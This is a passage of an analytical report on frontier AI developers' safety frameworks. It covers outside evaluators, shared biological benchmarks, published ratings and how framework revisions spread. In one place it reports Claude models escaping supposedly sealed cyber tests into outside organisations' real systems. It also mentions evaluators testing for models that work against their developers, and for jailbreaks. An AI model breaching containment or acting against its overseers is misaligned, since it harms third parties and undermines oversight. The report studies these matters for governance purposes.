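Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test a developer's models for dangerous capabilities. Other outside organizations only write a test, which the developer runs itself. The table separates these two roles. Its sources are evaluators' own pages and system cards, which are the reports developers publish with new models. Most of these sources date from 2025 and 2026.

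| Outside body | Main subject | Tested models from | Supplied tests or scoring methods to |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of control, AI research | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | |
| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour | Anthropic, OpenAI | |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Biology, cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI | |
| US National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Anthropic | |
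| SecureBio | Biology | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI |
| Deloitte's biosecurity team, formerly Gryphon Scientific | Biology | | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| FutureHouse | Laboratory research | | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Models that work against their developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | |
| Gray Swan | Attacks that hijack or jailbreak models | | Anthropic, OpenAI |

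Anthropic had the British and American institutes test Claude Opus 4.5 before its release, and OpenAI gave CAISI and SecureBio early versions of GPT-5.5. METR tested internal models from four developers for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists Apollo Research among the outside testers. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* names Apollo and the UK institute as testers of that model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds Gray Swan. A developer may have a private contract with an evaluator even where the table cell is empty.

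Some of these bodies rely on the same specialists. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) credits Deloitte with Anthropic's questions on bioweapons knowledge and Gryphon Scientific with helping to write two of OpenAI's question sets. Gryphon's specialists became Deloitte's biosecurity team, so the two suppliers are not fully separate. Governments also buy from the same specialists as developers. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio has a research contract with CAISI and a part in another with the EU AI Office, so a government's test may not be a fully independent check on a developer's.

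Amazon, G42, Magic and Microsoft published four of the eight thresholds about novices, but none of them appears in the table. Unless they have private arrangements with the same evaluators and contractors, something else must explain their wording.

### How a score comes to stand for a threshold

Turning a written biological threshold into a test takes specialist work. Someone has to write suitable questions, keep them off the internet, and find experts willing to take the same test.

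Few organisations can evaluate models' virology capabilities, and it makes little sense for every developer to pay for this separately. SecureBio has licensed its evaluations to several leading developers. Its Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models solve problems in laboratory work, often from both text and images. Anthropic describes the test as shared across major developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

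A test also needs a pass mark. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) suggests that expert performance can be "a natural threshold for ruling out risk". This assumes that a model doesn't add an unacceptable risk if the novices it helps still perform well below expert level. The Forum admits that choosing the level of performance that matters is among the hardest parts of the work, which makes it attractive to use an expert average that somebody has already measured.

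Virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, and both Anthropic and OpenAI compare their models with that score. The written threshold concerns how much more a novice could do with the model, but in practice the test measures whether the model alone answers virology questions better than a virologist. A developer that rewrote its threshold but kept the test and the pass mark might well make the same decisions as before.

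Anthropic uses the virology test to rule out danger, so a high score means only that the test can't rule it out. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then decide based on all the evidence rather than any single score.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common benchmarks were the virology test, parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, and a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Models had nearly mastered the last two by June 2025, so the virology test was the most informative of the three.

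### One virology test in several reports

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the hardest version of the test, in which a model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. It scored 47.7%, more than twice the experts' average of 22.1%. This and other results led Anthropic to keep the safeguards it requires at its lower biological threshold. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio and reported that all the models it compared had beaten the same expert average. The two companies word their thresholds differently, but both used the same expert score for comparison, and neither could use its result to dismiss the danger.

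The figure is less reliable than its repetition suggests. OpenAI calls it a median, while SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives it as an average. SecureBio also gave each virologist questions from their own specialism, while the models answered the whole test. Compared on the same questions, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. This comparison is fairer and more worrying, but the two system cards use the simpler figure.

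Reports that name the same test may describe different tasks. OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have stopped registering improvement, and a reader who saw only those scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

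Google DeepMind also used the easier version for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared the model with earlier Gemini models and left out the human scores, so readers couldn't tell whether it had outscored the experts. Reed and colleagues added human scores for Google DeepMind's six chemical and biological tests. Gemini scored above the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the other three, although the virologists had taken a harder version of their test than Gemini had.

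Anthropic and OpenAI got opposing results from a second shared source of questions, FutureHouse's ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in laboratory procedures. Anthropic used the multiple-choice version, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.7%, above the human baseline. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require answers in the models' own words, and all the models it tested, including GPT-5.5, scored below the experts' 54%. The two companies tested different models, so the results aren't directly comparable. But if the industry had adopted OpenAI's version as its common test, developers could have cited it as evidence that a bottleneck remained.

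Bengio and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out biological misuse. The three companies shared a virology test, which may have affected the timing. A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, adds xAI and describes all the changes as happening within about three months. A shared test can stop being informative for several companies at about the same time, so four similar announcements don't necessarily reflect four separate findings.

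### Common tests without common thresholds

Developers can use the same cybersecurity test without having the same thresholds. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes three sets of tests that the firm used with OpenAI, including CyScenarioBench. Anthropic also used CyScenarioBench for Claude Opus 5, but of the two companies, only OpenAI has cyber thresholds that a CyScenarioBench result could trigger.

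Anthropic said in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it had no cyber threshold because it was highly uncertain whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Irregular can measure how well a model breaks into computers, but it can't determine how much harm would follow or how much of it Anthropic should tolerate.

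For the biological thresholds, companies wrote similar sentences about novices before they looked for ways to test them, and some then found the same supplier. Shared tests therefore can't have produced the original resemblance, though they could affect the wording later if developers revise their thresholds to fit what suppliers can measure.

### What an outside evaluator can add

A developer has an incentive to test its own model gently, since a worrying result can mean delay and expense. Ho and Berg suggest that readers might therefore trust tests by outside bodies more. An evaluator that works with several developers can also run the same test in the same way on all their models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, would have every developer run every test that any of them runs, which would make the set of tests more robust and the results more comparable.

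Even then, refusals can make models' scores hard to compare. In one assessment of an unreleased model, SecureBio found that two earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. A low score from a model that refuses so often may reflect good safeguards or poor knowledge, so SecureBio has to adjust for refusals before it can rank the models.

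Outside evaluators can also disagree with the developer. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. It found stronger guardrails than in OpenAI's previous leading model, but called the help GPT-5.5 might give expert attackers "a critical biosecurity consideration". This concern is a useful correction because the field mostly tests for help to novices. CAISI, working with other parts of the US government, found that GPT-5.5 showed no broad increase in dangerous biological capability over a version of GPT-5 with its refusals removed.

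METR was blunter about Anthropic, concluding in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. An evaluator that publishes such criticism is making its own judgement, even if several developers use that evaluator.

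### When the shared part is wrong

The cost of a common evaluator is a common error. Suppose three developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. If the developers use three unrelated tests, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. If they share a test and its blind spot, the chance is one in ten. The percentages are invented, and real tests would fall somewhere between these extremes. But the developers would look equally unanimous in both cases.

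A supplier's influence can also extend beyond the test. SecureBio gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics, which several of them used to remove material from their training data. If a list omitted a topic, SecureBio's tests might omit it too, and the score would not reveal the gap. Much of the field's idea of good testing also comes from people who build the tests. Staff from SecureBio and METR, for example, helped write *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how developers should report such tests. The standard is sensible, and Reed and colleagues used it to find real omissions: none of the three system cards they examined specified concretely what result would overturn its conclusions.

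Contractors can also make mistakes when running tests. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed cyber tests and entered outside organisations' real systems. Enterprise DNA attributes the escapes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor over internet access. Meta and Google reportedly each linked unintended model actions in 2026 to tests run with the same contractor.

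These incidents show how one supplier's arrangements can cause trouble at several companies, which outsiders might take for separate discoveries about separate models. They don't show that any threshold was in the wrong place, because the failures were in containment. Relying on contractors can also interrupt testing. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them with new requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

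### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, six companies made a looser promise in the White House Accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators still faced an uneven balance of power and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

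Anthropic's first named partner was the consultancy Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and Faculty had earlier helped Anthropic build a computational biology test. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture seems not to meet that standard.

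Six METR employees followed on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish and may demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture by default because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR's other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic, have no access to the team's work. These barriers protect trade secrets and should also make it harder for one developer's unpublished reasoning about thresholds to reach another through a shared evaluator.

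OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what employees tell its team unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

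METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may learn more than any other outsider about how each interprets its thresholds. The agreements are unlikely to bring the biological thresholds closer together soon, because OpenAI's initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. SecureBio is also an Anthropic partner, with a different level of access from METR's. If it gained similar access at OpenAI, it could compare how the two companies use virology scores to make decisions.

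## Do published comparisons and ratings make frameworks more alike?

Published comparisons may have made safety frameworks slightly more alike in outline, but there is little sign that they shaped the biological thresholds. Between March and December 2025, companies filled at most six of the 24 gaps that METR had found in their frameworks. Two companies rewrote their frameworks soon after receiving low scores from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, but both weakened provisions that SaferAI had scored.

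### How the comparisons work

METR describes frameworks without grading them. For the first edition of its *Common Elements* report, in August 2024, METR read the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and listed eight components that the three shared. The November edition kept the list but used Anthropic's policy as rewritten in October. In March 2025, METR compared twelve policies, including NVIDIA's, and checked whether the nine newer ones had the same components. The list now had nine components because METR had split the conditions for a halt into separate components for deployment and development. The December edition quotes the EU's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 alongside the companies' text.

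METR built the list from what the first three companies had in common, so those three were bound to match. It then used the list to compare everyone else. Anything the later companies shared among themselves, but not with the first three, would be missing from the table. NVIDIA, for example, promises regular safety drills, which helped it earn SaferAI's highest mark for escalation procedures, but METR's table has no row for drills.

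SaferAI published its ratings in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and Stelling and colleagues later updated them. Each company's mark on each of the 65 criteria comes with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". The marks reflect whether a framework includes a process, not how good the process is. A company could therefore score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

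In the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of them about safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but left the grading to its own panel. So when both organisations criticise a company for the same omission, they are largely applying the same criteria.

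*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) offered another method, grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, but didn't apply it to any company.

The raters don't always agree on which company is ahead. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The institute's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company trying to please all of them would get conflicting assessments of how much it needed to change.

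### From description to checklist

In 2007 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder published a study of how American law schools responded to magazine rankings. They used the term "reactivity" for people changing their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Law schools moved money and effort towards whatever the rankings counted, and some improved their numbers without improving the education they offered.

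The same thing could happen to safety frameworks. If METR publishes a table with an empty cell beside a company's name, the company might add a paragraph to its next revision to fill it. The next edition of METR's report would then show more similarity between frameworks. METR wouldn't have to intend this, and it presents its report as a description of current practice. But G42 has promised to benchmark itself against industry standards, and a table of what other companies include is an obvious place to look for them.

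Stelling and colleagues want their ratings to make frameworks more alike to some extent. They argue that when one company's framework includes a commitment, this is evidence against rivals' claims that the commitment is impractical. They also argue that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But they warn that companies may make strong commitments mainly to look good. In that case, ratings would make the frameworks more alike than the practices behind them.

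Companies have clearly responded to the Future of Life Institute's rating by cooperating with the institute, which counts whether a company answers its survey as one of 37 indicators. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Five companies also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

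SaferAI influenced G42's framework much more directly, by helping to write it, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The framework came third in their ratings with 24%, and earned 90% for both its risk committee and its external audits. Those marks may be deserved, but G42 had the rater's advice while it was drafting, so its score is weak evidence of how companies react to a published rating.

### Did companies fill the gaps?

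If METR's list had worked as a checklist, companies that wrote their frameworks after August 2024 should have included more of its elements than those that wrote earlier. Apart from the three companies on which METR based the list, only Magic and Naver had published by then. In the March 2025 table, those two average 6 of the nine elements, barely fewer than the average of 6.4 for the seven companies that published later.

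The average for the later group combines very different counts. G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements, and Amazon and Meta had eight, while xAI had five and Cohere and NVIDIA had three. All four companies with fuller frameworks had outside help. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which had published its own advice on what to include, and SaferAI helped G42.

A second test is to track the empty cells over time. In the March table, 24 of the 108 cells were empty. The next table compares those gaps with METR's December 2025 edition.

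| Company | Missing in March 2025 | Present by December |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Halting development | None of these |
| Cohere | Capability thresholds, deployment safeguards, halting deployment, halting development, full testing of abilities, timing of evaluations | Deployment safeguards |
| Magic | Halting deployment, full testing of abilities | None of these |
| Meta | Timing of evaluations | Timing of evaluations |
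| Naver | Capability thresholds, security of model weights, halting development, full testing of abilities | None of these |
| NVIDIA | Capability thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, full testing of abilities, timing of evaluations, accountability | Halting development, accountability |
| xAI | Halting deployment, halting development, full testing of abilities, accountability | Halting deployment, accountability |

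Companies filled a quarter of the gaps and lost only one of the 84 elements they already had, xAI's timing of evaluations. This would support the checklist explanation if the companies had changed their frameworks, but of the four that filled gaps, only xAI clearly did so in this period, replacing a February draft with a final version in August. Unless Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA also published new texts, METR counted their four gaps as filled because it read the same words differently.

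Both companies that lacked accountability measures added them, but none of the five that lacked a commitment to full testing made one, and none of the three without capability thresholds added any. A paragraph on accountability is fairly easy to write, but a capability threshold commits a company to testing for something and acting on the result. A checklist that mostly prompts companies to add the easy parts would make frameworks look more alike without bringing their thresholds any closer.

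To isolate the effect of the list, we would need to know whether elements on it spread faster than elements that METR left out:

$$\text{effect of the list} = (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}) - (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}).$$

The share of listed elements that frameworks contain rose from 84/108 to 89/108, or about 5 percentage points. Nobody seems to have measured the same share for unlisted elements. If frameworks were simply getting longer, that share would have risen too, and the list might have had no effect.

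SaferAI's much longer set of criteria offers a rough substitute for one company. xAI went from five elements to six on METR's list, but its SaferAI score fell from 18% in July 2025 to 16% after it revised its policy. We would expect this if xAI had used METR's table as a guide. If it were responding to raters in general, its SaferAI score should have risen too. But the two-point drop may be noise, since Anthropic's score also slipped, from 35% to 34%, even though SaferAI was probably marking the same policy both times.

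### The biological thresholds

Neither METR's list nor SaferAI's criteria specify where a company should set a biological threshold. A company gets credit for having one whether the threshold covers help to a chemistry graduate or to a complete beginner. Ratings could therefore encourage every company to adopt a threshold without making the thresholds match.

The comparisons could still have spread particular ideas, because METR prints the companies' wording side by side. In its August 2024 edition, METR quoted OpenAI on helping people with "basic training in a relevant field" and Google DeepMind on "significantly enabling a non-expert". Anthropic's policy, quoted in the same report, referred more generally to models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Two months later, Anthropic revised its policy to include a threshold about people with basic technical backgrounds,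 and METR's November edition included wording about novices from three companies.

This is the most plausible example of a comparison affecting a biological threshold, but the case for it is weak. A major policy revision probably takes longer than two months, and Anthropic's staff could have read OpenAI's framework themselves at any time since December 2023. The comparison may have mattered more to Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft, which published their frameworks six months after METR had collected the existing wordings in one document. Even so, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks contained the idea of a novice threshold before METR's comparison.

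### Low scores and weaker frameworks

The two companies that revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working did not change them in ways that would earn higher marks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. The August version says only that the company "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so.

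xAI also dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The company may have decided that its benchmarks were poor measures of danger, or it may have wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing its own line. Neither reason has much to do with a rating. METR continued to count xAI among the companies with capability thresholds because of its refusal test.

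Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, two months after SaferAI had given it 20%. Stelling and colleagues identified several ways in which the new text was less specific than version 2.0:

- The threshold for accelerating AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new one refers only to "historical rates".
- Two cyber thresholds became one, without the earlier quantitative benchmarks.
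- The company had named three internal councils that oversaw the framework. It now refers to an "appropriate governance function".
- It had said that it would update its safety cases, its structured arguments that a model is safe enough. It now says that it may.

These changes lowered Google DeepMind's marks on the affected criteria, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for them. METR's table does not show the changes, since it lists the company as having all nine elements in both March and December. A company can keep every element on such a list while making most of them vaguer.

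The same revision did add harmful manipulation, one of the four types of risk that SaferAI suggests covering. This might be a response to the rating, but the EU's code of practice, which also came out in July 2025, names manipulation too.

The Future of Life Institute's grades give little more support to the idea that ratings drive improvement. Of the eight companies in both its December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. The two editions aren't strictly comparable, since the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the results, so the grades do attract bad publicity, but that alone doesn't seem to have been enough to raise most companies' grades.

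Meta failed the institute's first index in 2024, and Zhipu AI received a D+ or lower, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Both had promised at Seoul that May to publish a framework, but by June 2026 only Meta had done so. If the bad grade caused Meta to publish, something else must explain why it didn't have the same effect on Zhipu. The companies' different investors, customers and governments could explain the difference, but then the grade would be only part of the reason Meta published.

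Raters have also repeated some criticisms for several editions without result. The institute says that thresholds are rarely quantitative, a weakness it says was also present in earlier editions. In July 2026 it told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative ones. It also found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic published a long explanation of its change, which makes the change easier to judge than Google DeepMind's edits, but it was again the opposite of what raters wanted.

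### Ratings or new laws?

Laws began requiring much of what raters look for at about the same time. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU's code of practice, and California's law requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that adds thresholds in 2026 therefore both satisfies the law and fills a gap in METR's table. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

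The raters have made their own influence even harder to separate from that of the law. METR now lists legal requirements beside each element, and the institute gives its reviewers a guide to the relevant laws. A company's compliance team could use either document to prepare for regulators, even if it didn't care about the company's grade.

Comparing companies with different legal exposure partly gets around the problem. Cohere, Magic and Naver are probably less exposed to the new laws than Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI. In METR's March table, each group had twelve gaps. By December the less exposed group had filled one and the more exposed group had filled five. This fits legal pressure better than pressure from ratings, which should have affected both groups. But the more exposed group also has more money and staff for rewriting policies, the numbers are small, and California's law had not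 yet taken effect.

Laws and ratings may give companies opposing incentives when they decide how firmly to word their promises. SaferAI rewards firm commitments, but California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to write "may" instead of "will". xAI and Google DeepMind both moved towards "may" in their revisions. They made these revisions before the law took effect, so the fines can't be the whole explanation, but if the two companies were weighing SaferAI's ratings against the risk of promising too much, they gave more weight to the risk.

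## When one developer changed its framework, did the others follow?

Developers have seldom copied one another's revisions. Only one of four changes that could have spread reached three leading developers within months. That change was a clause that makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Developers more often revised a threshold when their own models came close to it.

The timing of revisions can help distinguish imitation from shared evidence. Developers that imitate a leader should revise their frameworks after it does, while several developers responding to the same evidence should revise in the same direction after a study appears.

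### The revision record

Anthropic gives the fullest account of its changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of every version since September 2023, with reasons for most of them. Other developers explain their revisions in announcements, if at all. The table leaves out first editions.

| Date | Developer and version | Main change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
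| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is far from a threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Recommended security levels for its thresholds | Lessons from using the framework and working with outside experts |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need stronger protection |
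| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Dropped persuasion and the low and medium risk levels | A sharper focus on specific risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Mass misuse is likelier through a jailbreak than through theft |
| August 2025 | xAI, final version | Dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft | None found |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added manipulation and merged two cyber thresholds | Its own research, for manipulation |
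| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Ended its unconditional pledge to pause | One company can't control the overall risk |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Issued a new edition | None found |
| 2026 | Meta | Published its Advanced AI Scaling Framework | None found |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added tracked levels | To act before a model reaches a critical level |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Redefined its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons | The wording was ambiguous or didn't match the threat |
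| May 2026 | OpenAI, separate document | Covered manipulation again | To align with new laws |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announced a rewrite | Models were reaching thresholds that largely date from 2023 |

Amazon isn't in the table because it still had its original biological threshold in December 2025, and no later revision has come to light.

No developer gave a rival's revision as its reason for changing its own framework. This is only weak evidence against imitation, since a company has little to gain by admitting to it.

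Publication dates can also be misleading, because revisions take time to write. On 7 February 2025, in an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said a new version of its framework was coming and would reflect the past year's lessons. The new version appeared 67 days later. Anthropic's version 2.1 came out two weeks before OpenAI's new version, so it can hardly have influenced it much. Companies that publish revisions a few weeks apart were probably working on them in parallel.

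Anthropic itself makes the strongest claim that others followed. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its first policy. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. In the meantime, the British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice (Amodei, 2026). This kind of competition for staff could plausibly spread something visible, such as having a framework at all. It is less likely to spread a change in how a threshold is defined, because few job candidates will have read the definition.

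### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI listed persuasion among its four tracked risks in December 2023. The other leading developers didn't follow over the next sixteen months. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi considered the persuasion category one of the best features of OpenAI's original framework and noted that similar frameworks lacked it.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium risk in that category. OpenAI pointed to its existing ban on using its products to manipulate political views, and to the safeguards that support the ban. A policy researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider question for society and regulators. Neither explanation relies on evidence that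 models had become less persuasive or that persuasion was harmless.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, no other leading developer could copy the removal, since none had the category. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. METR confirms that version 3.0 covers it, and Google DeepMind presented the addition as an application of its own research. But the EU's code of practice had named manipulation two months before Google DeepMind's change. In May 2026, OpenAI returned to the subject in a document that covers the same four risks as the code.

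A new law best explains this case because it accounts for both Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation and OpenAI's partial return to it. OpenAI could have been following Google DeepMind, but it put manipulation in its legal document and not in its main framework, which suggests it was thinking about regulators.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic seems to have been the first to make its safeguards depend on what other developers did. A footnote in its October 2024 policy allowed it to lower them if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 with a framework that made its adoption of some measures depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

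In April 2025, six months after Anthropic, OpenAI added its own clause allowing it to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this to commercial pressure to release models quickly. Anterola and colleagues trace OpenAI's approach to the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what other models already make possible.

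This sequence looks more like imitation than the other cases do, but the three companies express the idea differently, and all faced the same problem. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download. That would have given Google DeepMind and OpenAI a new reason to worry about rivals with weaker safeguards, although it can't explain Anthropic's earlier footnote. Competition probably explains why all three wanted such a clause, and Anthropic's example may have made it easier for the others to publish one.

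Anthropic then made competitors' conduct much more central. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. As worded in July 2026, it covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has that lead.
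- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover a situation in which several close competitors have uneven safeguards, which may be the most likely one. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the commitment to match the others. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover, and that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

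Anthropic's commitment about better safeguards is in effect a written promise to imitate a rival's safeguards, though not its thresholds. Future similarities between their safeguards could therefore come from this promised copying.

Conditional promises also make agreement harder to interpret. If two developers each promise to be strict only when the other is, they may both end up strict or both end up lax, and they would match either way.

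### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this a public commitment, and the promise didn't depend on what rivals did. Version 3.0 replaced it with both plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what rivals do and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

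Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its framework. It could not tell from tests whether its models had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. RAND, for example, considered the strongest of its security levels "currently not possible".

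These reasons include neither a new finding about the danger nor a particular rival's change of policy. Anthropic was preparing for competition it expected. It worried that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, but it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI predicted that the change would influence what other companies did. GovAI hoped they would start publishing risk reports, as Anthropic had newly committed to do, but feared they would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

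There is little sign so far that other companies followed Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. But OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework, so if the finding was based on that text, OpenAI had loosened its pledge ten months before Anthropic did. Google DeepMind revised its framework two months after Anthropic, but the known change, the introduction of tracked levels, makes mitigation start earlier.

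OpenAI's planned rewrite would be a better test, because OpenAI has had time to study Anthropic's version. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by late November 2026, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release.

Dropping the pledge also didn't stop Anthropic from pausing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company suspended the general release of new frontier models on 30 November 2026. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), it also postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer under an unchanged framework. Comparing only the frameworks' texts would miss these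 decisions and could make Anthropic look less willing to stop than it was.

### Known and novel weapons

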